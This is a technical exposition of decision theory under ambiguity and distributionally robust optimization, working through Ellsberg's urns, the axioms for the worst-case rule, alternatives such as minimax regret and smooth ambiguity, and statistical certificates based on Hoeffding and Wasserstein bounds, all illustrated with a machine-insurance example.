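No single probability can explain the choices that Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people prefer a known fifty-fifty chance both to a bet on red and to a bet on black from an urn with an unknown mix of the two colors. If they relied on a single probability for the unknown urn, they would have to think that red and black each have a chance below one half, but the two chances must add up to one.

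His other example uses a single urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Winning colours | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Someone who assigned a single probability to each colour would make the first choice only if they thought red was more likely than black. Yellow wins in both two-colour bets, so they would make the second choice only if they thought black was more likely than red. The two choices together violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any event in which two options pay the same. They fit the worst-case rule, because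 the lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow.

The common dislike of unknown odds could be a mistake, although the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues is evidence against that. However, the experiment does not favor the worst-case rule in particular, since several milder criteria also predict this dislike.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

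*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives the standard derivation of the rule, which starts from a person's choices and works back to a set of distributions. Four of its six axioms also appear in ordinary expected-utility theory. The person can rank all the options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, an option that is at least as good as another whatever happens is ranked at least as high, and the person is not indifferent among all the options. The other two axioms are certainty independence and uncertainty aversion.

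Ordinary theory includes a stronger axiom, independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order. The worst-case rule violates this axiom. Suppose decision A leaves the machine uninsured and has a worst-case risk of 5, while policy C has a risk of 6 − 6q and a worst case of 5.4, so A ranks above C. Mixing each of them half and half with A reverses the order. The first mixture is just A, with a worst case of 5, but the second has a risk of 3 + 2q and a worst case of only 4, because C's risk is low at the values of q where A's is high.

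Certainty independence requires the order of two options to stay the same after mixing with a third only when the third has the same result whatever happens. Full cover is such an option, with a sure loss of 4. Because a sure loss cannot offset the losses of the option it is mixed with, A still ranks ahead of C: a half-and-half mix with full cover has a worst-case risk of 4.5 for A and 4.7 for C.

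Uncertainty aversion concerns two options that the person likes equally. Any mixture of them must then be at least as good as either. Someone who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn should not object to letting a coin choose the colour. (This presupposes that the coin can hedge against the unknown mix, which is the disputed assumption about timing.)

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions, the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set. If losses are measured in units of utility, this is the same as minimising the worst-case expected loss. In outline, the proof assigns each option an equivalent sure loss, which is the sure loss that the person finds equally bad. Certainty independence implies that adding a fixed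 amount to every loss adds the same amount to the equivalent sure loss, and that doubling every loss doubles it. Together with uncertainty aversion, this implies that the equivalent sure loss for the sum of two losses is never more than the sum of their equivalent sure losses. A function with these properties is the maximum of a family of linear functions, each of which is an expected loss under some probability distribution.

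The person's choices alone determine the set. Suppose the owner finds A as bad as a sure loss of 5, and a reversed bet, which loses 10 if the machine keeps running, as bad as a sure loss of 9. Then the highest q in the owner's set is 0.5 and the lowest is 0.1. The axioms do not involve the true distribution, and the theorem does not imply that the set contains it. If the true q is 0.7, the owner's choices are still consistent, but A has a risk of 7, which is above the worst case of 5 calculated from the set.

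A distributionally robust analyst instead starts with a set of distributions built from data and derives the choice from it. The axioms can support using the worst-case rule, but whether the set contains the true distribution is a statistical question.

### Three conditions that leave only the worst case

The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues reports a justification that suits the analyst better, because it takes the set of distributions as given. The underlying theorem, by Delage and colleagues, uses three conditions. The first applies to decisions with known odds. If the loss distribution of each of two decisions does not depend on which member of the set is true, the decision with the lower risk is at least as good. The other two conditions come from their definition of an ambiguity-averse criterion. Under the subset condition, a decision is at least as good as another if its possible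 loss distributions are a subset of the other's. Under the dominance condition, it is at least as good if its risk is no higher under every distribution in the set.

Decision A shows why these conditions allow only the worst-case rule. Its risk is at most 5 for every q from 0.1 to 0.5, so by dominance it is at least as good as a sure loss of 5. Now consider a fair coin that costs the owner 10 if it lands heads. A would have the same loss distribution if q were 0.5, so by the subset condition the coin is at least as good as A. The coin has known odds and a risk of 5, so it is equivalent to a sure loss of 5. The owner must therefore treat A as equivalent to a sure loss of 5, which is its worst-case risk. The same reasoning works for other decisions if one can imagine lotteries with the required known odds, which is roughly the technical condition that the theorem adds.

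Few people who measure risk by expected loss would reject the known-odds condition, and dominance is hard to dispute. The subset condition is much more questionable. Suppose the owner can sign a repair contract with a fixed price of 5 or a flexible one whose price will be 3 or 5, depending on a court ruling, and either ruling could have any probability. The flexible contract can never cost more than the fixed one. But by the subset condition, the fixed contract is at least as good, because a sure price of 5 is one of the flexible contract's possible distributions. An owner who also accepts dominance must therefore be indifferent between the two.

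In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that avoids this result by taking a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With equal weights, the flexible contract, whose risk runs from 3 to 5, has a value of 4 and so beats the fixed contract. Any positive weight on the best case gives the same ranking. The uninsured machine's risk runs from 1 to 5, so the owner would insure at 4 only if the worst case had a weight above three quarters.

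Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, compare the same loss under different sets of scenarios and require that enlarging the set never lower the measured risk. The measured risk for a set must then be at least as high as the risk under any single scenario in it. If it also cannot exceed the risk under the worst scenario, it must equal that risk. Averaging over scenarios satisfies all their conditions except the requirement about enlarging the set, so the argument for using the worst case depends on that requirement.

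Fadina and colleagues point out that a risk manager may want to violate the condition. If the owner considers only q = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the average risk of A is 4. If a new study then makes q = 0.1 a serious possibility, the average falls to 3, which seems a sensible response to good news, but the worst-case risk remains 5.

The condition has more appeal for a regulator who sets capital requirements using models that banks supply. A bank could reduce an average by adding optimistic models, but not a worst case, although it could still leave out a pessimistic model. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange uses a worst case over scenarios to decide how much collateral traders must post.

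The three-condition theorem is correct, but it will not persuade someone who doubts the worst-case rule. That person has the same reason to doubt the subset condition, which already gives no weight to the chance that things are better than the worst case.

### Nature has no motive

An upper bound on the risk over a set of distributions holds for every distribution in the set, however the true one arose. The bound therefore holds even if nature is not an adversary. Critics often object that it is not, since a breakdown does not become more likely because the owner has cancelled the insurance. Kuhn and colleagues describe the adversary as fictitious, and neither derivation above relies on one.

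This reply answers the literal objection, but nature's indifference is not a reason to look only at the highest risk. Kuhn and colleagues hope that minimising the worst-case risk also lowers the risk under every distribution in the set, but it may not. Moving from A to full cover lowers the worst-case risk from 5 to 4 but raises the risk at q = 0.1 from 1 to 4.

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) describes judging a decision by its worst case as a trade-off between a guarantee and performance in other cases, and illustrates it with an urn. A player sees 50 balls drawn with replacement, guesses the share of black balls in the urn, and loses the squared error of the guess. The obvious guess is the share of black balls in the sample. A more cautious player guesses a weighted average, with a weight of 0.9 on the sample share and 0.1 on one half.

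The cautious rule lowers the highest risk, averaged over samples, from the obvious guess's 0.0050 to 0.0041. It has a higher risk than the obvious guess only when the share of black balls is below about 24% or above about 76%. If a tenth of the balls are black, for example, it raises the risk from 0.0018 to 0.0031. Averaged evenly over all shares, the obvious guess is slightly better, at 0.0033 against 0.0035. Whether the cautious rule is worth using therefore depends on which shares are plausible, which the worst-case rule doesn't take into account.

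### One extreme distribution can decide everything

The worst-case risk of A is ten times the highest q in the ambiguity set, so the other values in the set don't affect it. Suppose nine engineers put the breakdown probability at 0.1 and a tenth puts it at 0.41. A then has a worst-case risk of 4.1, and the owner insures. If the tenth engineer had said 0.39, the owner would not have insured.

A defender of the worst-case rule can answer that the set of distributions was badly chosen. The owner did not have to include the tenth engineer's figure, just as Scarf's newsvendor can rule out an implausibly high demand. Fadina and colleagues list a criterion, proposed by Gajdos and others in 2008, that makes this step explicit. The decision-maker first selects part of the available set, according to their attitude to imprecise information, and then applies the worst-case rule to that part. This may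 well produce better decisions, but much of the decision-maker's judgement now goes into drawing the boundary, and the rule still fully counts a distribution just inside it while ignoring one just outside.

*Robust risk measures* (2026) also criticises worst-case figures as often too conservative and too sensitive to the radius, and proposes averaging over the ball instead. For an ordinary expected loss, this can remove all the protection. The risk of A is linear in q, so its equally weighted average over any range centred on 0.3 is 3. This equals the nominal risk, so the owner leaves the machine uninsured. Averaging has more effect with the convex risk measures common in finance, where unfavourable errors raise the measured risk by more than favourable ones lower it.

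### Taking plausibility into account

Two later criteria keep the aversion to unknown odds but let more plausible distributions count for more. In the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), the decision-maker assigns a probability to each distribution in the set. Averaging the risks with these probabilities would be ordinary Bayesian practice, so the model first passes each risk through an increasing function φ that exaggerates high values. Written for losses, the value of a decision is

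φ⁻¹(E_μ[φ(R(Q, d))]),

where μ contains the probabilities of the distributions Q. A common choice is φ(x) = e^(αx), where a higher α means a stronger dislike of ambiguity.

Suppose the owner gives q = 0.3 a probability of one half, and 0.1 and 0.5 a quarter each. The average risk of A is 3. With α = 1, the value of A is 3.87, so the owner still declines full cover at 4. With α = 2, it is 4.33, so the owner insures. As α grows, the value approaches the worst-case risk of 5. At moderate α, the value also depends on how plausible each q is. If the owner gives 0.5 a probability of just 1% and puts the rest on 0.3, the value at α = 1 falls to 3.06, while the worst-case risk is still 5.

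The drawback is that somebody has to supply μ. An owner who could not name one probability for a breakdown now has to say how likely each possible value of that probability is. The worst-case rule requires only a decision about which distributions belong in the set.

Variational preferences, introduced by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), need a penalty instead. The value of a decision is

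sup_{Q in U} [R(Q, d) − γ(Q)],

where γ(Q) is zero for the most plausible distribution and larger for less plausible ones. The worst-case rule is the special case in which γ is zero throughout the set. In an earlier version by Hansen and Sargent, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from a reference distribution.

If the penalty for the machine is 50(q − 0.3)², A's risk minus the penalty is largest at q = 0.4, where it is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. This is less than 4, the price of full cover, so the owner leaves the machine uninsured. If the penalty were half as large, the maximum would be exactly 4, the same as the price of full cover.

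Variational preferences give up certainty independence, so rescaling all the losses can reverse a choice. Suppose every amount triples, so a breakdown costs 30 and full cover costs 12, while the penalty stays at 50(q − 0.3)². Nature now chooses q = 0.5, and A is valued at a loss of 15 − 2 = 13. This exceeds the 12 for full cover, so the owner insures, although only the scale has changed. An owner might welcome extra caution when more is at stake, but restating the losses in a weaker currency would cause the same reversal unless the owner also adjusted the penalty. The exponential form of smooth ambiguity behaves the same way.

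Penalties can also help when the ambiguity set might leave out the true distribution. In a criterion that Cerreia-Vioglio and others proposed in 2021, the search for the worst case includes distributions outside the set, with a penalty for their distance from it. If the penalty is 50 times the squared distance from the range 0.1 to 0.5, the worst case for A is q = 0.6, and A is worth 5.5. This removes the set's sharp boundary and, in this case, makes the owner more cautious than the worst-case rule does.

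### Choices that reverse when information arrives

Ellsberg's urn with 90 balls also poses a problem for the worst-case rule when the decision-maker learns something partway through. At the start, a person who follows the rule prefers the bet on black or yellow, which has a known 2/3 chance of winning, to the bet on red or yellow, whose chance could be as low as 1/3. Somebody then draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow.

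If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the choice is between black and red. The usual way to update a set of distributions is to apply Bayes' rule to each one. Given that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is then between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so the person now prefers red and would pay a small fee to swap bets. They could have predicted before the draw that they would want to swap, and that swapping, perhaps for a fee, would leave them winning on red or yellow, which is the bet they turned down at the start.

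The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that such problems count against treating ambiguity aversion as rational. Someone who minimises expected loss under a single distribution, and updates it by Bayes' rule, never plans a choice they can foresee wanting to undo.

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that the worst-case rule avoids the reversal when the set of distributions is what they called rectangular. If a rectangular set contains one distribution with a given chance of yellow, and another with given chances for the remaining colours once yellow is ruled out, it also contains the distribution that combines those chances. The decision-maker can then find the worst case one stage at a time, so planning ahead gives the same answer as deciding at each stage.

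In the urn example, this repair adds distributions that the person knows to be false. The chance of yellow could be 0, if all 60 unknown balls are black. Red could be certain once yellow is ruled out, if all 60 are yellow. A rectangular set must also contain the combination of these two, a distribution in which every ball is red, although the person knows that only 30 of the 90 are. The lowest chance of winning on black or yellow then falls from 2/3 to 0, so the person chooses red or yellow from the beginning. This removes the reversal, but it also removes the preference for black or yellow that the theory was meant to explain.

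Rectangular sets are more natural when the uncertainties at successive stages are separate, such as demand in two unrelated markets. Another solution is to choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it, but the decision-maker may later be tempted to abandon the plan, just as an owner may be tempted to ignore a coin toss. These problems don't affect a decision-maker who acts once and learns nothing before the outcome.

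### Minimax regret

The main rival to the worst-case rule compares each decision with the best one available under the same distribution. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, sets the two criteria side by side. For an ambiguity set U, the largest regret of decision d is

sup_{Q in U} [R(Q, d) − R*(Q)],

and the minimax regret rule picks the decision for which this is lowest. Blesch and Eisenhauer credit the rule to Niehans in 1948.

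In the two-outcome example, the largest regret from going uninsured (decision A) is 1, at q = 0.5, where A costs 5 and full cover (decision B) would have cost 4. B's largest regret is 3, at q = 0.1, where B costs 4 and A would have cost 1. The regret rule therefore picks A, while the worst-case rule picks B. An owner who worries about regret counts the money wasted on unnecessary insurance, which B's worst-case risk does not measure.

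Regret also leaves out losses that no decision could have changed. This matters to a newsvendor who knows only that demand will be between 90 and 140. Each paper costs 1 and sells for 5, so an unsold paper costs 1 and a missed sale costs 4 in lost profit. If the newsvendor minimises the worst-case cost of ordering too many or too few, the best order is 130, which keeps that cost to at most 40 for any demand in the range. If the newsvendor instead maximises the worst-case profit, the best order is 90. For any order of 90 or more, the worst case is a demand of 90, so each extra paper lowers the worst-case profit by 1.

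The two calculations differ by 4 times average demand, the profit that an order exactly matching demand would earn. The newsvendor has no control over this amount, yet including it lowers the order by 40. The regret rule gives an order of 130 either way, since the amount cancels. In Scarf's problem the newsvendor knows average demand, so the difference is a constant and both versions of the worst-case rule agree. Someone who could go bankrupt might still have good reason to care about total profit, including the part that depends on luck alone.

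In Blesch and Eisenhauer's urn example, worst-case risk and worst-case regret agree because a player who knew the share of black balls could guess it exactly and lose nothing, which makes regret equal to risk. More generally, the two criteria rank decisions identically whenever the optimal risk is the same under every distribution in the set.

The regret rule has its own drawback, because an option nobody takes can change the choice between two others. Suppose the insurer adds a speculative policy, E, that costs 8 and pays 24 after a breakdown. The owner then loses 8 if the machine keeps running and gains 6 if it breaks down, so the risk of E is 8 − 14q.

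| Decision | Worst-case risk | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no insurance | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B, full cover | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| E, speculative policy | 6.6 | not available | 5.6 |

At q = 0.5, E has a risk of only 1, which raises the regret of A there from 1 to 4. The owner now chooses B (full cover) over A (no insurance). Adding E changes the choice even though E is the worst of the three by either standard and the owner does not buy it. Decision theorists call this dependence on irrelevant alternatives. The worst-case risk of a decision depends on that decision alone, so adding E does not change how worst-case risk ranks A and B.

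A defender of regret can reply that E is relevant because it changes how much an owner who knew q could have saved. That accurately describes what the rule measures, but the rule's result therefore depends on which options the analyst lists. This may be harmless when the budget or menu is fixed, but a seller who can add options could use them to steer the customer.

Maximum regret over an ambiguity set is also harder to compute. The risk of a fixed decision is linear in the distribution, but the optimal risk R*(Q) is concave, so subtracting it makes regret convex in the distribution. With two outcomes, checking both ends of the range is enough, as in the table, but with many outcomes the set can have a huge number of corners, and regret may have a local peak at each one.

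## When the worst-case optimum bounds the out-of-sample risk

The arguments for the worst-case rule do not imply that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. An owner who budgets 4 for the machine because the worst-case optimal risk is 4 therefore needs some assurance that the true risk is no higher. If the owner builds the set from a random sample, statistical methods can provide this assurance as a probability. For most of the samples that could have been drawn, the worst-case optimal risk is at least as high as the true risk of the decision taken.

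### The guarantee and its proof

*Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) defines a "certificate" as an upper bound on the out-of-sample risk that depends only on the data. A certificate's reliability is the probability that the bound holds. The aim is a certificate that is both low and reliable, because a reliable certificate can still be too high to use. The largest loss that any outcome could cause, which is 10 for the uninsured machine, is a perfectly reliable certificate but is useless for setting a budget.

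Let U be an ambiguity set built from N observations, P the true distribution and d̂ the robust decision. Suppose that the set contains P, an event known as coverage, with a probability of at least 1 − η:

Pr(P is in U) ≥ 1 − η.

Then

Pr(R(P, d) ≤ W(U, d) for every decision d) ≥ 1 − η,

and in particular

Pr(R(P, d̂) ≤ W*(U)) ≥ 1 − η.

Kuhn and colleagues state this result in their survey but omit the short proof. Whenever the sample yields a U that contains P, R(P, d) cannot exceed W(U, d) for any decision d, including d̂, because W(U, d) is the worst-case risk over all distributions in U. Since d̂ attains the lowest worst-case risk, W(U, d̂) equals W*(U), and the second bound follows. U contains P with probability at least 1 − η, so both bounds hold with at least that probability.

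The proof does not require a convex loss, a saddle point or a limit on the number of decisions. The probability 1 − η describes how often, across repeated samples, the method produces a range that contains q. Once the owner has seen three breakdowns in ten observations, the range from 0.1 to 0.5 either contains q or does not. The bound applies to the expected loss, so an uninsured machine with a risk below 5 can still cost its owner 10.

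### Choosing from the same data

The owner uses the ten observations twice, first to build the set and then to choose a decision. With ordinary estimates, this double use causes the optimizer's curse, and separate confidence bounds for each decision do not prevent it. In the earlier example, ten decisions all have a true risk of 5, and their estimation errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Adding 1.64 to an estimate gives an upper bound that holds with 95% probability for any one decision picked in advance. But if the decision-maker picks the decision with the lowest bound, that bound holds only if all ten do, so it fails with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

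If the ambiguity set contains P, the worst-case risks of all decisions bound their out-of-sample risks at once, so the bound holds whichever decision the data favour. The bounds can fail only if the set misses P. A decision-maker who prefers an option that does not minimise the worst-case risk, or who stops an optimisation algorithm early, can still use the worst-case risk of the chosen decision as an upper bound with the same confidence.

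One can also make the separate bounds hold simultaneously by lowering the failure probability of each. If each of the ten fails with a probability of at most 0.5%, the probability that any of them fails is at most 5%. This raises the margin from 1.64 to 2.58 standard deviations, and with a thousand decisions it would be 3.89. Kuhn and colleagues describe a family of guarantees that start from such separate bounds. If there are infinitely many decisions, the analyst can apply the bounds to a fine grid of them, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of decision variables. Statisticians therefore often replace the count with a measure of how varied the possible loss functions are. The coverage argument needs none of these corrections, but it requires the set to capture the whole distribution and not just the risks of the available decisions.

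### Disappointment and excess risk

The guarantee concerns out-of-sample disappointment, the true risk of the chosen decision minus its in-sample risk. If L is a certificate for d̂, then

R(P, d̂) − R(P̂, d̂) ≤ L − R(P̂, d̂)

whenever the certificate holds, so the allowance for disappointment is the certificate minus the in-sample risk. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues has a plus sign there, which is a mistake. For decision A, with a certificate of 5 and an in-sample risk of 3, the allowance is 2, whereas the plus sign would make it 8.

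The other common measure, excess risk, is the regret R(P, d̂) − R*(P). Kuhn and colleagues note that statisticians mostly use excess risk and operations researchers mostly use disappointment. The two can differ widely. Full cover always costs 4 and has a certificate of 4, so disappointment never occurs, but its excess risk is 3 if the true q is 0.1.

Coverage also limits the excess risk. Let d₀ be the truly best decision. If U contains P, then

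R(P, d̂) ≤ W*(U) ≤ W(U, d₀),

and subtracting R(P, d₀) shows that the excess risk is at most W(U, d₀) − R(P, d₀). This is the most that nature could add to the risk of the best decision by moving away from P. In a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ε, no distribution is further than 2ε from P, so the excess risk is at most 2ε times the Lipschitz constant of d₀. With a radius of 0.2, this comes to 4 if A is the best decision and 0 if B is. Nobody can calculate the bound without knowing which decision is best, but it does show that robustness costs little when the best decision is insensitive to the outcome.

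### How much coverage ten observations give

Everything now depends on the probability of coverage. When the owner chooses between A and B, only the upper end of the range for q matters, because the risk of A increases with q and the risk of B is constant. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of N independent observations between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by more than t with a probability of at most

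exp(−2Nt²).

With ten observations and a margin of 0.2, as in the example, this is e^(−0.8), or about 0.45. The inequality therefore guarantees only about 55% confidence that q is no higher than the upper end of the range. Setting the expression equal to η gives the margin needed for a chosen confidence level:

t = √(ln(1/η) / (2N)).

For 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.387 with ten observations and 0.122 with a hundred.

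Hoeffding's inequality applies to any distribution between 0 and 1, so it is loose for outcomes that can only be 0 or 1. An exact binomial calculation shows that a margin of 0.2 is large enough in at least 83% of samples of ten, whatever the true q. An exact 95% upper limit is the value of q at which the probability of no more breakdowns than were observed is 5%.

| Method, 95% confidence | Upper limit on q, 3 of 10 | Worst-case risk of A | Upper limit on q, 30 of 100 | Worst-case risk of A |
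|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.687 | 6.87 | 0.422 | 4.22 |
| Exact binomial limit | 0.607 | 6.07 | 0.384 | 3.84 |

With ten observations, the robust decision under both methods is to buy full cover at 4. With a hundred, an owner who uses Hoeffding's inequality still buys cover, while one who uses the exact limit leaves the machine uninsured. Both guarantees are valid, and the owners disagree only because Hoeffding's inequality is looser than the exact limit.

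A ball-shaped ambiguity set limits deviation from the estimated distribution in every direction, although only deviations that raise the expected loss do harm. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, instead use one part of the data to find a provisional decision and the other part to calculate an upper bound on its expected loss. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution under which the provisional decision's expected loss is within that bound. The worst-case optimal risk cannot exceed the bound either, because the provisional decision is one of the available decisions.

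They split the data because Hoeffding's inequality requires the loss function to be chosen without looking at the observations used to compute the limit. Their experiments replace the inequality with a sharper bound that uses the sorted losses. For the machine, a provisional choice of A gives a range for q with an upper limit but no lower limit. The missing lower limit makes no difference when the alternative is full cover. But the earlier policy D, with a risk of 6 − 4q, would have a worst-case risk of 6 because q could be 0, so a set designed around one decision can give another an unnecessarily high worst-case risk.

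### Coverage in many dimensions

With many uncertain quantities, coverage becomes expensive. Kuhn and colleagues present a theorem of Fournier and Guillin (2015) about the Wasserstein distance between a sample and the true distribution. For d uncertain quantities, with d above 2, and a large enough sample, a type-1 ball around the empirical distribution contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 1 − η if its radius is at least

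(ln(c₁/η) / (c₂N))^(1/d).

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on how quickly the probability of extreme outcomes falls. The radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), as does the distance between the sample and the true distribution, so halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data.

Raising the confidence, by contrast, increases the radius only slightly, because η appears only inside the logarithm. With ten quantities, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence increases the radius by less than 9%.

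The theorem assumes independent observations. Suppose the owner's ten observations come from five pairs of machines, and the machines in each pair share a power supply and always break down together. The sample then contains only five independent observations, and the confidence that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees for a margin of 0.2 falls from 55% to 33%.

It also assumes light tails, which here means that the expected value of exp(‖Z‖^α) is finite for some α above 1. Bounded and normally distributed outcomes satisfy this, but lognormal and Student t outcomes do not. With heavy tails, an outcome can be too rare to appear in the sample yet far enough from it to add a great deal to the Wasserstein distance. The analyst has to assume a limit on the tails, since a sample cannot establish one.

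Finally, the observations must come from the same distribution as the next outcome. If the distribution may have shifted, the analyst can add the largest plausible shift to the radius. For instance, if the owner has records of a hundred similar machines and thinks their breakdown probability differs from q by at most 0.05, the Hoeffding margin grows from 0.122 to 0.172. The guarantee then depends on the 0.05 bound being correct, and that bound has to come from outside the sample.

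Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, combine several imperfect sources by giving each its own ambiguity set, with a size and shape that suit its flaws. They then keep only the distributions that belong to every set. This intersection lies inside each set, so the worst-case optimal risk can fall but not rise. The intersection may also have lower coverage than the separate sets. If each of two sets misses the true distribution with a probability of 5%, the intersection can miss it with a probability of up to 10%. The intersection can also be empty if the sources contradict one another, and Şen and colleagues note that checking for this is computationally hard in general.

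Some popular sets cannot achieve coverage when the true distribution is continuous. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around the empirical distribution gives positive probability to each observed value. A continuous distribution, such as that of temperature, gives each single value a probability of zero, so the ball cannot contain it, whatever the radius or sample size.

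### Why coverage is more than the bound needs

A set that does not contain the true distribution can still give a valid upper bound on the out-of-sample risk. If the owner buys full cover because it attains the worst-case optimal risk of 4, the true risk is also 4, even if q is 0.9 and the set only includes values up to 0.5. The bound only requires the chosen decision's worst-case risk to be at least as high as its true risk.

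Suppose the true q is 0.51 and the owner always uses a margin of 0.2 with ten observations, buying full cover in a tie. The upper end of the range is too low when there are three or fewer breakdowns, which happens in about 16% of samples. But with two or three breakdowns the owner buys full cover, for which the certificate is correct. The certificate therefore fails only with zero or one breakdowns, in about 0.9% of samples.

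The gap between the radius needed for coverage and the radius needed for the bound is much larger in many dimensions. Suppose the loss is a weighted sum of ten independent normal quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the decision-maker chooses weights with a Euclidean norm of 1. Over a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the sample, the worst-case risk of each decision is exactly ε above its sample average loss. All the certificates therefore hold once ε is at least the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. With 95% probability, a radius of 0.43 is enough for a hundred observations and 0.043 for ten thousand. The same increase in data reduces the radius in Fournier and Guillin's theorem by only 37%, because that ball must also capture details of the distribution that do not affect the risk of any of these decisions.

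In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues describe a similar result for a much wider class of problems. If the true distribution is continuous and the loss depends smoothly on the decision, a type-1 radius of the order √(ln m / N) can support such guarantees, where m is the number of uncertain quantities. Their later survey lists several other ways to reach the rate N^(−1/2). In linear prediction, for example, only the weighted sum of the inputs matters, so the analyst can reduce the problem to one dimension. Gao (2023) proves a bound with this rate for Wasserstein balls by limiting how far the average loss can be from its expected value, without requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. Blanchet and colleagues base the radius on how far one must move the empirical distribution before a target quantity, such as the best decision, takes its true value. That distance also shrinks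 at the faster rate of N^(−1/2).

Empirical likelihood provides a similar calibration for divergence balls. The ball contains all distributions Q whose divergence from the sample, the sum of p̂ ln(p̂/Q) over the observed values, is at most c/(2N), where p̂ is the share of the sample at each value. (The survey omits the factor of 2, which this divergence requires.) Lam (2019) shows that the lowest and highest optimal risks in this ball form a confidence interval for the true optimal risk. If c is the quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom at the chosen confidence level, the probability that the interval contains the true optimal risk approaches that level as the sample grows. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2021) extend the result to other divergences.

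There is only one degree of freedom because the target, the optimal risk, is a single number, so c does not grow with the number of uncertain quantities. If the true distribution is continuous, this ball never contains it, so the guarantee cannot come from coverage.

These guarantees are approximate in small samples. A nominal 95% upper limit corresponds to c = 2.71. For the machine, the upper limit on q is then 0.378 with 30 breakdowns in 100, close to the exact 0.384. With 3 breakdowns in 10, it is 0.558, well below the exact 0.607. If the true q is just above 0.558, the limit is too low in about 9% of samples of ten instead of the intended 5%.

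### How fast the radius should shrink

If the ambiguity set never shrinks, the certificate stays too high however much data arrive. Scarf's newsvendor, who knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand, faces a worst-case optimal risk of 40 when b = 4. If demand is normal, the optimal risk is 28. More data give more precise estimates of the mean and standard deviation but do not close this gap, because many other distributions share both.

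Kuhn and colleagues explain how a Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution can shrink to a point without losing the guarantee. The analyst lets the failure probability η fall along with the radius as the sample size N grows, for instance as η = exp(−√N), so that the failure probabilities for all sample sizes have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the ball then fails to contain the true distribution for only finitely many sample sizes. If the loss does not grow too quickly with the outcome, the worst-case optimal risk converges to the true optimal risk.

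Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), summarised by Kuhn and colleagues, distinguish three cases according to whether the radius shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), at that rate or more slowly. Sampling errors in an average loss shrink at the rate N^(−1/2), so this comparison shows whether the added margin shrinks faster than the errors. The table shows the three cases for decision A when the true q is 0.3. With a hundred observations, all three radii are 0.1, which adds 1 to the estimated risk and makes the certificate hold in about 99% of samples.

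| Radius | Margin on A's risk at N = 10,000 | Probability that the certificate holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10/N | 0.01 | 59% |
| 1/√N | 0.10 | 99% |
| 0.316/N^(1/4) | 0.32 | almost 100% |

With the first radius, the margin becomes negligible next to the sampling error, so the robust method behaves like ordinary sample averaging and the probability that the certificate holds falls towards one half. With the second, the margin stays proportional to the sampling error, and the analyst can set the reliability by choosing the constant. A radius of about 0.75/√N would give 95%. With the third, the margin dominates, so the certificate is almost always valid but higher than it needs to be. For divergence balls, the margin grows with the square root of the divergence, so the second case corresponds to a divergence limit proportional to 1/N.

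Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, keep the ambiguity set but minimise a weighted average of the nominal and worst-case risks. In the two-outcome example, equal weights give A a value of 4, halfway between its nominal risk of 3 and its worst-case risk of 5. This is the same as shrinking the range for q to between 0.2 and 0.4. If the weight on the worst case falls to zero as the sample grows, the minimum weighted average converges to the true optimal risk, even with a set like Scarf's. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, some weight makes this minimum an unbiased estimate of the optimal risk. Such an estimate gives the right budget on average, but it is not a certificate because it will be too low in some samples.

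### The least conservative bound

Many sets give valid certificates, and Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021) determine which is best under the demanding requirement that the probability of underestimating the risk must fall at least as fast as e^(−rN) for a chosen number r. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the lowest certificate that meets this requirement as N becomes large is the worst-case optimal risk over the likelihood ball described earlier, with its divergence limit fixed at r instead of c/(2N).

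In the two-outcome example, let r be 0.0823, the divergence between a sample with 30% breakdowns and a true q of 0.5. If 30% of the observations are breakdowns, the ball's upper limit for q is 0.5 and A's worst-case risk is 5. For any true q, the chance that the upper limit is below q is at most e^(−0.0823N), which is about 0.44 with ten observations and 0.0003 with a hundred.

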